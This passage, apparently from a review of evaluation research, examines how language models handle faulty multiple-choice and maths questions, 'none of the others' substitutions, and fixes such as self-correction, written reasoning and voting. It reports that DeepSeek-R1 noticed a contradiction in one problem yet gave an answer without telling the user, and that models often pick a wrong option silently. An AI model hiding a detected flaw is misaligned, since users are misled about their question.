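The first column is hard to interpret, because choosing an option can be sensible under that scoring rule. If p is the chance that the option is right, the expected score is 4p − (1 − p), which is positive whenever p is above 20%. If a model calculates 25 and 25 isn't in the list, that may be evidence that it made a mistake. If it then assigns a 25% probability to the answer being 30, it should choose 30.

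That excuse is much weaker in the last column, where the prompt includes instructions for questions with no correct option. With these instructions, raising the penalty from half a point to two points made little difference.

In some of these cases, the model did point out the problem before choosing an option. The models wrote out their reasoning first, but Kim and Jung scored only the final answer, so a reply that explained that no option matched and then picked the nearest one would count as a failure. Kim and Jung also offered "ABSTAIN" only when the correct option was missing, so they could not measure how often the models would wrongly abstain when it was present.

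The models may do worse outside maths. On 340 MMLU questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option for 42.2% of the questions it had solved, compared with 12.8% in maths. Kim and Jung caution that the two sets also differ in other ways, such as the number of options. A plausible reason for the gap is that a model can calculate a maths answer and detect that it is missing from the options, while a wrong option in law or history may look nearly right.

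Results for Jev and similar models, which only give probabilities, also suggest that the quality of the wrong choices matters. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) removed every correct choice and added "none of the above". The models picked "none of the above" 93 to 100% of the time when the remaining choices were random, but only 7 to 37% on lists from European Court of Human Rights cases.

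When every option was wrong and "none of the above" wasn't offered, the models' average confidence in the option they chose was still 0.74 to 0.87 on two of the three datasets. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) similarly found that removing the right answer barely lowered the confidence of models that answer questions about videos. A tester therefore can't use a high probability for the chosen letter as evidence that the question has a correct option.

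There is less evidence about questions with two correct options. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* argues that models may treat several options as correct and pick the best. If so, a model that chooses A might also accept "5 × 5". Asking about each option separately would show whether it accepts both.

### Contradictions and other flawed premises

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, built a benchmark called PCBench from maths problems without answer options. It has 1,200 flawed problems, with 100 for each combination of four kinds of flaw and three levels of difficulty. The flaws are:

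- a new statement that contradicts a given fact
- a false conclusion from the given facts, like "20 in all"
- a partial solution with a mistake in it, which the model has to continue
- a full solution with a mistake in it, followed by a question about something else.

Direct contradictions were the easiest flaw for the fifteen models to detect, and mistakes in partial solutions were the hardest. DeepSeek-V3 caught over 55% of the direct contradictions without being prompted to look for them. Across all four kinds of flaw, its detection rate fell from about 48% on the easiest problems to 29% on the hardest.

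The overall rates need some care to interpret, because only the first two kinds are faults in the facts of a question. In the last kind, PCBench would count a model as failing if it answered the new question correctly without mentioning the old mistake.

The table shows how often some of the models reported the flaw, and how their output length changed on the easiest problems. A length of 2 means the model wrote twice as many tokens as it did for the sound version.

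| Model | Flaw reported, no prompt to check | Flaw reported, told to check | Length, no prompt to check | Length, told to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% | 1.12 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 73.2% | 1.39 | 2.03 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% | 1.75 | 1.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6% | 67.7% | 2.71 | 1.06 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 69.8% | 1.62 | 1.19 |
| o3-mini | 14.4% | 73.2% | 3.90 | 3.11 |
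| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% | 2.36 | 2.00 |

Reasoning models didn't reliably report more flaws, but they often wrote far more. In one question, Mariah used a quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn, which is 91 yards, but she also used 182 yards. DeepSeek-R1 noticed the conflict and went back over it several times in its reasoning. It then decided to ignore the quarter and gave 364 yards as the total for Mariah and her grandmother, without telling the user about the conflict.

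*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) found the same pattern when a problem lacked a needed fact. Reasoning models wrote two to four times as much. They often identified the missing fact early but kept guessing what the user meant. Telling DeepSeek-R1 to check the question may have helped it stop. With that instruction, its average output on the flawed PCBench problems fell from 2,590 tokens to 1,014, almost the same as for sound problems.

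*Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested models on contradictory descriptions of where objects were on a map, like saying that A is east of B, B is east of C and C is east of A. Over 380 samples, GPT-4o recognised the contradiction 15% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 58%, o1-mini 91% and o4-mini 99%.

The prompt offered "INCONSISTENT" as an answer, which probably explains much of the gap between o4-mini's 99% here and its 4% on PCBench. The type of problem matters too. Even when the facts were consistent, GPT-4o had trouble following long chains of directions and got about 73% of the east-west relations wrong, so it had little chance of noticing a contradiction.

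The 99% may also rest on very few contradictions. Lin and colleagues' maps have 20 objects, which form exactly 380 ordered pairs. If the samples are all the pairs from one map, the models saw the same contradictory facts 380 times, each time with a different question. Lin and colleagues also give no false-alarm figure.

More recent open models still have trouble with contradictions. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested sixteen of them on logical deductions and found that they did worst at detecting contradictory premises. Long chains of steps were not their main difficulty. Reasoning models did better but were still unreliable, and the result depended on where the contradiction appeared.

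### Asking whether the question is faulty

Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, measured the effect of the prompt on 1,000 faulty science questions that students had written. About a tenth of the full collection is multiple-choice, including questions whose options are invalid. The researchers asked each question in three ways:

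| Model | Just answer | Answer, or say what prevents an answer | Does this question have an issue? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 10.8% | 40.1% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0% | 24.5% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 48.6% | 88.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10.2% | 27.8% | 75.2% |

Ahn and colleagues conclude that the models can recognize the faults but don't apply that ability when answering. They read 646 pairs of replies in which GPT-4 had found the fault only when asked about it. In about 35% of the pairs, GPT-4 had gone straight to the arithmetic without checking whether the situation made sense. In about 25%, it had answered the part that could be answered and ignored the rest.

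The last column overstates the models' ability to spot faulty questions, though, because every test question was faulty and a model that always answered "yes" would score 100%. The models might have flagged sound questions too. When Gema and colleagues had models look for errors in MMLU, most of the questions that the best set-up flagged were sound.

A correct "yes" can still come with a bad reason. One question starts with several decks that contain 543 clubs in total and gives Jake 561 of them. GPT-4 gave a valid reason, that Jake has more clubs than the decks contain, but added that a standard deck has only 13 clubs, which is irrelevant when there are several decks.

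Like Ahn and colleagues' test, PCBench doesn't include sound problems with the instruction to check for errors, so it can't measure how many false alarms the instruction causes. Tong and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They trained one version of Qwen3-8B only on problems with answers and another to say "I don't know" when a problem had no answer. The second scored 88.0% on ordinary school arithmetic, compared with 93.9% for the first. Some of that loss may come from refusing sound problems.

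### Whether choosing silently is a mistake

A model told to "Respond solely with A or B" cannot object without breaking the instruction. If it picks A when neither option is correct, it has done what the user asked. Similarly, an exam candidate who gets 25 and sees only 30, 35 and 15 will usually mark one of them, because a blank earns nothing and the examiners may have made a mistake. A program that reads only the letter may also fail if the model writes a paragraph instead.

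The results support this defence in part. Góral and colleagues found that models identified the problem more often when the prompt no longer told them to give only a letter, or when it let them reason first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's jump from 0.1% to 99% shows how much one sentence of permission can matter. Some models obeyed even when no option could be mistaken for a nearly correct answer. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still picked an option every time when the only answers to an addition were random nouns such as "chair" and "apple".

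But obedience to the format can't fully explain this. PCBench's problems aren't multiple-choice, and most models still answered most of the flawed ones without comment. Kim and Jung told models exactly when to abstain, but GPT-5 still chose a wrong option on 10% of the questions it had solved, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 19%.

The main argument on the other side is that people need to know when their question is faulty. A teacher checking a new exam with a chatbot would not learn about the fault from an answer of just "A", and a student might conclude that 30 is the right answer. In one of Góral and colleagues' questions about cleaning with bleach, the options were to leave the container open indoors or to mix the bleach with ammonia. GPT-4o mini chose the open container, which is less dangerous but still bad advice.

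Models can also refuse to choose any of the options when there is a strong enough reason. On 50 questions where every option was unsafe or blatantly wrong, GPT-4o refused to choose 88% of the time without a hint, though it never refused on the same study's addition problems. Instructing it to pick an option regardless lowered the refusal rate to 68%.

If the format has room for a comment, a chatbot can choose a letter and add a warning, such as "B, but the correct answer is 25 and it isn't listed." This would largely satisfy both the examiner, who needs a letter, and the user, who needs the correct answer. A tester can run the questions once with a strict letter format, to see what a program that reads only letters would receive, and once with room for a comment, to see whether a person would learn that the question is faulty.

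## Whether a fall in accuracy shows that the model matches patterns

When accuracy falls although the meaning of a question has stayed the same, some researchers conclude that the model matches patterns. By this they mean that it answers from learned associations with the form of a question, without working out what the question says. The argument has four steps:

1. Training rewards a model for predicting text.
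2. Some surface features tend to accompany right answers, so the model learns to rely on them.
3. A perturbation removes such a feature and leaves the meaning alone.
4. A system that relied on the feature therefore loses more accuracy than one that works from the meaning.

In the apple question, the feature might be the exact wording. If the training text often paired "A shop has 40 apples" with the answer 25, a model could give 25 without subtracting, and a new wording might break the association.

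The first step is true of the main stage of training, but it proves little. A model that can subtract will predict the text after "40 − 10 − 5 =" better than one that can't, so the same reward can produce surface associations, arithmetic or both. Step 2 needs evidence that exams contain such features and that models use them. Step 3 needs a change that does nothing else to the question. Step 4 needs a comparison, because a system that works from the meaning may also lose accuracy. Bayes' rule shows why the comparison matters:

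new odds of pattern matching = old odds × P(fall | pattern matching) ÷ P(fall | working from meaning).

If accuracy would fall this far 90% of the time for a model that matches patterns and 60% of the time for one that works from meaning, the fall multiplies the odds that the model matches patterns by only 1.5. Most of the dispute is about how likely such a fall is for a model that works from meaning.

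The distinction between recall and reasoning is also not very sharp. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation narrowly, as reproducing training text almost word for word, which helps a model only when a question's wording stays nearly the same. It points out that people usually can't work out the meaning of an unfamiliar term from an exam question. When an MMLU question asks for a definition, people have to recall it too.

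### Answering without seeing the question

The most direct test of step 2 is to show a model the options without the stem. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) did this with 12 models and 1,000 questions from each of three exams. Every model scored well above guessing. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC's school science questions, where guessing gives about 25%.

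Using clues in the options isn't always shallow. The researchers sorted 180 of the models' written explanations by strategy. Some relied on a superficial cue, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the model recalled facts about the options, ruled out false ones or guessed the missing question, which a student who knows the subject could also do. When a model guessed the question and chose the right option on ARC, its guess had the same meaning as the original 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong option.

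Caution is needed because the models may have been trained on some of the questions, although none of their guesses matched an original word for word. A written explanation also may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

One of the shallow successes shows how to test for a cue. The question asked what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. When Gemini 2.5 Pro saw only the options, it chose the car engine because it was the only one not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle.

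Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder Than Questions*, measured how much the options matter when the question is visible. They compared the model's two highest-scoring options, here called A and B. If L is an option's log-probability with the question and L₀ is its log-probability without it, then

options' part = L₀(A) − L₀(B),

question's part = [L(A) − L(B)] − [L₀(A) − L₀(B)].

A choice is option-driven if the first part is larger. In open models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, 20 to 40% of choices were option-driven when the prompt listed the options. The share rose to 50 to 60% when the model saw only the stem and the scorer measured the probability of each option's text.

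Option-driven choices are often right. When Llama 3.1 8B chose a letter on MMLU, it got about 68% of the questions right, and option-driven choices accounted for 14 of those 68 percentage points. So roughly a fifth of its right answers depended more on the options than on the question. This may overstate the role of the options, because a choice counts as option-driven even when the question also supports it, but less strongly than the options do.

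### Replacing the right answer with "none of the others"

The best-known tests of this argument replace the right answer with "None of the other answers", so any association between the question and the words of the original answer no longer helps the model.

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, did this to 13,346 MMLU questions and to 950 questions from a Spanish university-entrance exam that had never been public. They tested 16 models in English and Spanish, without worked examples and without asking for written reasoning. These are some of the results for MMLU in English:

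| Model | Original | Right answer replaced | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 24 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 46 points |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 26 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 78% | 30% | 48 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 72% | 60% | 12 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 57 points |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 29% | 11 points |

The paper's headline figures, an average loss of 57% on MMLU and 50% on the private exam, are relative losses, not percentage points. Relative losses can make a weak model look better than it is. Llama 2 7B lost 27.5% of its score, the third-smallest loss of the 16 models, but its accuracy after the change was barely above guessing.

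Sánchez Salido and colleagues call DeepSeek-R1 70B the most robust model and suggest that it reasons better than models with higher original scores. But its original scores look too low. It got 60% on the private exam in English and 77% on the same questions in Spanish, while no other model had a gap of more than four points. Some of its English answers may have been unreadable. After the change, it scored 54% in English, well below o3-mini's 77% and GPT-4o's 69%.

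Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a smaller and more careful version of this experiment on MedQA. They replaced the right answer in 100 questions with "None of the other answers" and kept the 68 questions where a clinician confirmed that this was now correct. All six models wrote out their reasoning.

| Model | Original | Right answer replaced | Net questions lost | Fall |
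| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 6 | 8.8 points |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 11 | 16.2 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 18 | 26.5 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 23 | 33.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 25 | 36.8 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 26 | 38.2 points |

(The paper's text assigns the three falls in the middle differently, with 26.5 points for GPT-4o and 33.8 for Claude, so secondary reports may disagree. The figures here follow the paper's table, where each fall matches the scores beside it.)

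Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should score the same on both versions, because the clinical reasoning is the same. This argument uses step 4 without the comparison, and assumes that a system working from the meaning would lose no accuracy.

*LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) tested this change and others on twelve open models of up to 14 billion parameters. Replacing the right option with "None of these" lowered accuracy more than typos, missing letters, "All of the above" or "Both A and B" did. On MMLU, the largest loss from typos was 10.6%, for Phi-3.5-mini. But on MUSR, a set of reasoning problems based on short stories, the "None of these" replacement raised accuracy, which pattern matching would not lead us to expect.

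### Other explanations and how to test them

The change does several things at once, and each of them could lower the score:

| Possible cause | Control that separates it from pattern matching |
| --- | --- |
| The model has learned to avoid "none" options | Put "none" in place of a distractor as well, and count how often the model chooses it in each version |
| Ruling out every option is harder than recognising one | Give the same questions to people who know the subject |
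| A remaining option has become acceptable | Have an expert answer the changed question without seeing the key |
| Too few questions, or random sampling | Use more questions, and repeat the original ones to get the noise floor |
| The scorer misreads the answer | Have people mark a sample of written answers to both versions |
| The model was nearly undecided | Keep only questions that it answers correctly in every repeated run |
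| The model has memorised the exam | Use new or private questions |

*None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes a control for models' avoidance of "None of the above" as an answer. It tested 28 models on MMLU questions and had every model reason in writing. Average accuracy was 73.8% on the original questions, 67.4% when "None of the above" replaced a wrong option, and 35.0% when it replaced the right answer. So the phrase itself lowers accuracy by only 6.4 points, and most of the loss comes from having to choose it.

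This alone doesn't separate avoidance from pattern matching, because a model that never chose "none" would also do well when the phrase was a distractor. GPT-4o mini chose "none" on 48.7% of the questions where "none" was correct. Where "none" was wrong, the model scored 82.8%, so it chose "none" on at most 17.2% of those questions. The model could therefore partly distinguish the two cases, but it missed about half of the questions where "none" was correct.

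Some models did much worse than guessing. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9% in *None of the Others*, which ignorance alone can't explain, since a model that picked at random would choose the "none" option about a quarter of the time. Sánchez Salido and colleagues take such scores as a sign that these models rely almost purely on memorisation, but also suggest that the models have learned that "none" is rarely right. The second explanation is enough to account for the low scores, because a model that always avoided the option would score zero however well it understood the subject.

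Kodavali and Singh's results could also be explained by models favouring or avoiding the phrase "None of these". On MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, most models did slightly better when the phrase replaced a wrong answer and much worse when it replaced the right one, as they would if they avoided it. On MUSR, both results were reversed, as they would be if the models favoured it. Kodavali and Singh report that the models tend to choose such options when a question has only two or three answers to choose from.

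The wording of the "none" option also affects accuracy. In tests by Tam and colleagues where this option was correct, Llama 8B chose it 32% of the time when it was worded "None of the above" and 13% of the time when it was worded "Answer not found". For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 48% and 38%.

Tam and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B on examples in which "none" was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The scores for MMLU, after the more effective of two training methods, were:

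| Version | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original questions | 63.2% | 63.6% |
| "None" is the right answer | 28.5% | 57.7% |
| "None" is a distractor | 64.1% | 54.7% |

After the training, replacing the right answer lowered accuracy by 6 points instead of 35. The score on the original questions hardly changed, so the model probably didn't learn much about the subjects. It chose "none" more often, both when that was right and when it was wrong. But the average fall across the two "none" versions shrank from 17 points to 7, so the model also got better at telling the two versions apart.

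Avoiding a phrase because it is usually wrong is a learned association, so a defender of the argument could call it pattern matching. But the test was meant to expose a different association. Avoiding the phrase explains why the model misses the changed question, but not how it got the original right.

### A harder task, for models and for people

A model can answer an ordinary question by seeing that one option is better than the others. When the correct answer is "none of the others", it has to be sure that every other option is wrong. Suppose a model works entirely from the meaning and correctly rejects each distractor 90% of the time. With three distractors and independent mistakes, it will reject all of them 73% of the time (0.9³). If it rejects each one 80% of the time, that figure falls to 51%. A system with good but incomplete knowledge could therefore lose 20 or 30 points without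 any pattern matching.

Differences between subjects support this explanation. In the tests by Tam and colleagues, accuracy fell by 66% in business ethics and by 18% in college mathematics (these appear to be relative falls). Kim and Jung found a similar gap between maths and other subjects. In both studies, the gap probably arises because a model can more easily detect that the correct answer is missing when it can calculate that answer.

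In some questions, removing the correct answer makes one of the remaining options acceptable. One MMLU question asks what an unborn animal is called once it has developed the basic structure of its kind. Without "a fetus", the nearest answer is "an embryo", the stage before. Tam and colleagues removed such questions, and their screening left 73% of the questions in science and mathematics but only about half of those in the social sciences. Sánchez Salido and colleagues kept 95% of MMLU because their program checked only for options, such as "all of the above", that would clash with the new one.

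Broken questions probably don't explain most of the fall, though. Tam and colleagues found an average relative loss of 53% after their screening, close to the 57% in *None of the Others*. Their screening was rough because it relied on GPT-4o, which agreed with people on 72% of 200 sampled questions. Bedi and colleagues had a clinician check every question and still found large falls.

People lose marks on these questions too. In an experiment by DiBattista and colleagues, cited by Tam and colleagues, students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "none of the above" was the right answer. *WiCkeD* (2025), which adds the option to existing exams to make them harder, notes that the option can make examinees less confident, so they avoid choosing it.

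The students lost 20 points, or about a third of their score. In the tests by Tam and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 lost 25 points (28%) and the average model lost 39 points (53%). The questions were different, so we can't conclude that DeepSeek-V3 reasons like a student. But few people would say that the students were merely matching patterns, and they still lost 20 points. Step 4 requires a comparison of people and models on the same changed questions, which none of these studies made. Sánchez Salido and colleagues recommend it as future work.

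### Chance, scoring and undecided models

DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell by 8.8 points in the medical test, a net loss of six questions. By the formula for McNemar's test given earlier, that loss is significant at the 5% level only if the model went from wrong to right on at most one question. If it did so on two, it must have gone from right to wrong on eight, and the statistic is 6² ÷ 10 = 3.6, just below the 3.84 needed. Bedi and colleagues report that the fall was significant, but they do not report how many answers changed in each direction or any repeated runs of the original questions.

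The confidence interval for this fall runs from 2.7 to 18.9 points. The limits for all six models are whole multiples of 1/74, although the test had 68 questions, so the intervals may come from an earlier set of 74. Chance still can't explain the largest falls, since Llama 3.3 70B got 26 fewer of the 68 questions right.

The scoring method alone can cause a fall in accuracy. Cho and colleagues replaced one distractor with "Hello, everyone." and scored each option by the probability of its text after the stem. With Llama 3.1 8B, the greeting scored highest on 93% of the HellaSwag questions. It did so because it is short and common text, so the result reflects the scoring method more than the model's understanding.

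As a control, they measured how much the question raises an option's probability:

score = [log P(option with the question) − log P(option without it)] ÷ [−log P(option without it)].

Suppose the question raises the probability of option A from 1% to 10% and that of option B from 20% to 30%. A then scores 0.5 and B scores 0.25, so A is chosen even though B is still more probable. With this score, the model picked the greeting less than 0.2% of the time. The medical test is less open to this objection, because the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

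A model that is nearly undecided can switch options after any change. Its switches should go in both directions, as they did when Zhang and colleagues added meaningless text and average accuracy hardly changed. The falls in accuracy with "none of the others" are too large and too one-sided for such switching to be the main cause. Kim and Jung's results also suggest this, because models sometimes chose a wrong option even on problems they had solved in every run.

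### Questions that the model cannot have memorised

A model that has memorised an exam might lose its advantage after almost any change to the questions. *None of the Others* controls for this with a private exam, on which the average relative loss was 50%, compared with 57% on MMLU. Sánchez Salido and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the models had seen MMLU in training, but this is weak evidence because the two exams also differ in subject, difficulty and number of options. The 50% loss matters more than the gap, because the private exam's questions had never been published and memorisation can't explain it.

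The translations were a second control. If the models had memorised the original exams, they should lose more accuracy on them than on the translations. The paper claims that they did, but its averages show slightly larger losses on the translations. On MMLU, the loss was 56.9% in the original English and 58.4% in Spanish. On the private exam, it was 49.8% in the original Spanish and 50.2% in English. These gaps are too small to support either conclusion.

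A better test of memorisation uses two changes that should have opposite effects. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes the logic. A model that recalls an answer will tend to repeat it after a small edit that changes the meaning, and may fail after a paraphrase. A model that reasons should do the reverse:

| Apple question | Recalls the old answer | Works it out |
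| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 becomes 50 | 25 | 35 |
| Reworded, same numbers | May fail | 25 |

Both 25 and 35 are already among the options, so the first change alone would reveal a memorised answer. A fall in accuracy after adding typos can't reveal one, because even a model that subtracts correctly may misread a misspelled word.

*MatheMagic* (2025) tests models on newly generated problems with altered rules of arithmetic. The models gave the answer that is correct under the normal rules more often than chance would explain, which shows that a strong habit can override an instruction. But a model still has to calculate the normal answer to a new problem, so the result doesn't show that the models only recall answers.

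Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, tested familiarity using written answers instead of multiple-choice options. They took 100 Wikipedia introductions, wrote 12 questions about each, and replaced the names, numbers and dates with invented ones without changing the logic. For example, a question about the Apollo programme became one about a fictional space programme.

All nine models did significantly worse on the invented versions of the reasoning questions whose answers had changed. The largest fall was 15.7%, for one small model on one type of question, but the smaller models more typically fell by 7 or 8% over all the reasoning questions. When the models failed, they rarely gave the real-world answer. Familiar material therefore helps the models, but not mainly by letting them recall the answer instead of reasoning.

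Familiar names may help at least as much on questions whose answer is stated in the text as on questions that require reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B lost 7.0% on both kinds. The reasoning version of OLMo 3 7B lost 8.1% on the reasoning questions and 9.3% on those answered in the text. Unfamiliar names may be harder for a model to read and copy, perhaps because they break into unusual tokens.

### Signals inside the model

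All the evidence so far comes from answers. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, looked inside ten open models for a signal that separates true statements from false ones. Their method had four steps:

1. Join each question to one of its options, which gives a true or a false statement.
2. Feed the statement to the model and record the numbers that the network computes at the last token.
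3. Train a probe, a small separate program, to tell true statements from false ones using only those numbers.
4. Repeat this with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order or a translation, training a new probe each time.

They measured the signal by AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They measured how unfamiliar the wording was by its perplexity,

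perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of log P(token | earlier tokens)),

where N is the number of tokens. Perplexity is high when the model finds the text improbable.

On simple factual statements, the AUC for Llama 3.1 8B started at 0.96 or higher and fell as the wording became less familiar. It also fell on MMLU, even for questions the model answered correctly in their original form. This is the best evidence for step 2 that doesn't depend on "none" options or on how the answers are scored. It suggests that a model can answer correctly while its grasp of the fact depends on the wording.

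Some of the results don't fit that account. Translation into French or Spanish weakened the signal without making the text less familiar by this measure, and adding a negation left the signal intact. The signal also wasn't more robust on topics with more familiar text. It hardly weakened in Gemma 3 4B and weakened most in Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model. But when the researchers asked the Llama models directly whether a statement was true, the larger ones were slightly more robust.

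The method also can't separate fragile knowledge from trouble with reading. If a model can't make out a garbled statement, a probe can't show whether the model knows the fact. A tester could separate the two by having the model rewrite the statement in clean English and applying the probe to the result. If the signal returned, it would mean that the model had known the fact all along.

### Reasoning models and newer models

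The falls are generally smaller in newer models and in models trained to reason before they answer. In *None of the Others*, GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 57 points on MMLU and GPT-4o lost 26. In the medical test, the two reasoning models lost 9 and 16 points, while the other four lost between 26 and 38. All six wrote out their reasoning, so at least part of the difference seems to come from training the models to reason.

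DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini were also first trained to predict text, yet they got 84% and 79% of the medical questions right after the wording of the right answer was removed. A model that only matched words to questions could hardly do that. These results refute the strongest version of the argument, that any model trained to predict text must depend on the wording of the right answer.

A more limited claim still holds: models get some of their right answers from learned associations, and the share varies with the model and the question. The four main studies of "none" options tested older models, the newest from early 2025, but newer models also lose accuracy when questions are altered. GPT-5-mini did far worse than its average on the "none" version of the medical questions in *ReMedQA*, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the nine models that did worse with invented names in *MemoReason*.

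The smaller falls don't show which explanation was right about the older models, either. Written reasoning lets a model check the options one at a time, which would help with a harder task, but it may also reduce a bias against choosing "none". Researchers could measure how much each effect contributes by testing one model with its thinking stage on and off, using "none" as the answer in one version of the questions and as a distractor in the other. If thinking only made the model more likely to choose "none", its score would rise in the first version and fall in the second. Both scores would rise if thinking made the model better at judging the options.

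## Making answers less sensitive to faulty input

A chatbot's operator can make its answers more consistent without knowing why they vary. The easier fixes change the input text or the way the model answers, and the harder ones change the model itself.

### Correcting the question first

A spell-checker or a language model can correct a misspelled question before the chatbot answers it. Changing "shpo" back to "shop", for example, gives the chatbot familiar tokens.

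*Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) compared many remedies on classification tasks with errors in the instructions. Having the model correct the text itself worked best on average. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) also tested self-correction, using Alpaca, an early chat model, to judge whether film reviews were positive. A program that searched for harmful misspellings lowered Alpaca's accuracy from 89% to 52%. Judging by the reported gains, self-correction recovered a third of the loss, raising accuracy to about 64.5%, but lowered accuracy on clean reviews by about 1%. Neither study used multiple-choice exams.

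Rewriting can also do harm when nothing needs correcting. GPT-4o's paraphrases in *Brittlebench* started from clean questions, so they show roughly what a free rewrite costs. GPT-5 lost about 5 points. Llama 3.1 70B gained about 2 points when the prompt had no worked examples and lost nearly 4 when it had some. A spelling pass changes less text and should cost less, but most questions don't need one:

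net change = u × r − (1 − u) × c,

where u is the share of questions with errors, r is the number of points that correction recovers on those questions, and c is the number it loses on the others. In *WaLLM*, 9% of queries had spelling errors. If correction recovers 4 points on those and loses half a point on the rest, it gains 0.36 points and loses 0.46. It is therefore better to correct a question only when a spell-checker finds something wrong.

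The worst failure is for the rewriter to change a question's meaning without the user knowing. Given the apple question with "20 in all", it may change the total to 15, and the user will never learn that the figures disagreed. It may also turn 400 apples into 40, or replace the correct but rare "peroneal" with "perineal". Its instructions should limit it to correcting spelling. A program can then compare the numbers, units and negations in the two versions and reject the correction if any differ. The chatbot should also receive the original, so that it can still detect a contradiction.

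### Letting the model reason

Written reasoning needs no extra software. As mentioned earlier, it barely reduced Claude Opus 4.5's losses in *Brittlebench*, although it raised the scores:

| | Original questions | Perturbed questions | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without written reasoning | 92.0% | 89.2% | 2.8 points |
| With written reasoning | 93.0% | 90.6% | 2.4 points |

Romanou and colleagues found that reasoning corrected 4.1% of the answers and made 1.7% wrong, so it clearly helped. But the drop in accuracy caused by faulty input stays the same if scores on clean and faulty questions rise equally. For example, reasoning that prevents a subtraction error helps whether or not the question has typos. If the model misreads a damaged word, it may reason carefully about the wrong question.

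The reasoning got slightly worse on perturbed questions: GPT-5 rated it 2 to 3 points lower on a 100-point scale. Answers were more often correct when the reasoning was rated higher, but this may be partly because GPT-5 was given the correct answer while rating.

Reasoning helped much more against meaningless text. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to reason in writing on MMLU-Pro, instability fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points and worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. For GPT-5.4, they varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model thinks:

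| Reasoning effort | Accuracy without added text | Change with added text | Reasoning tokens per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.2% | −2.1 points | 0 |
| Low | 87.9% | −0.6 points | 129 |
| Medium | 88.8% | +0.2 points | 301 |
| High | 89.5% | −0.3 points | 486 |

Low effort roughly doubled the length of the output and sharply reduced both instability and worst-tail degradation. Raising effort from medium to high did not reduce worst-tail degradation further.

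The type of disturbance probably explains much of the difference from *Brittlebench*. Meaningless text leaves the question intact, and most of the new errors it caused in GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro were calculation errors, which reasoning can check. These largely disappeared at high effort, but the model still sometimes answered a different question or applied the wrong rule. Missing words and typos damage the question, and more reasoning can't always recover its original meaning.

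### Asking several versions and voting

Another remedy is to ask the question in several versions and take the most common answer. Suppose a model has a chance p of being right on each of five independent versions. The chance that at least three are right is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

If each answer is independently correct with probability p, the chance that at least three of five answers are correct is 84% for p = 70% but 32% for p = 40%. Voting makes the model's usual answer more likely to be chosen, so it helps when that answer is right and hurts when it is wrong.

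The 32% figure applies when the right answer needs a majority to win, such as when all the mistakes fall on one tempting distractor. If the mistakes are spread evenly over three distractors, two votes can be enough, and the right answer wins 51% of the time with ties settled at random.

An average accuracy of 70% doesn't guarantee that voting will help either. Suppose a model always answers half the questions correctly. On each of the others, it has a 40% chance of being right and always picks the same distractor when it's wrong. Its average is 70%, but voting lowers its score to 66% because the distractor usually wins the vote on the harder questions.

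The versions also share errors. If the user left out "not", all five paraphrases will lack it, and the five answers will probably all be wrong. Asking the same text five times reduces sampling noise but not the effect of the wording. Voting works best against the effects of option order, because the tester can vary the order directly. Four rotations take four queries instead of one, and the tester counts votes by the text of the options, not their letters.

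### Removing a preference for certain letters

PriDe, which Zheng and colleagues developed to remove the letter preferences they had found, gets much of the benefit of rotation for less. It assumes that

probability of a letter ∝ preference for that letter × belief in the option beside it.

It needs the probabilities of the letters but not the answer key:

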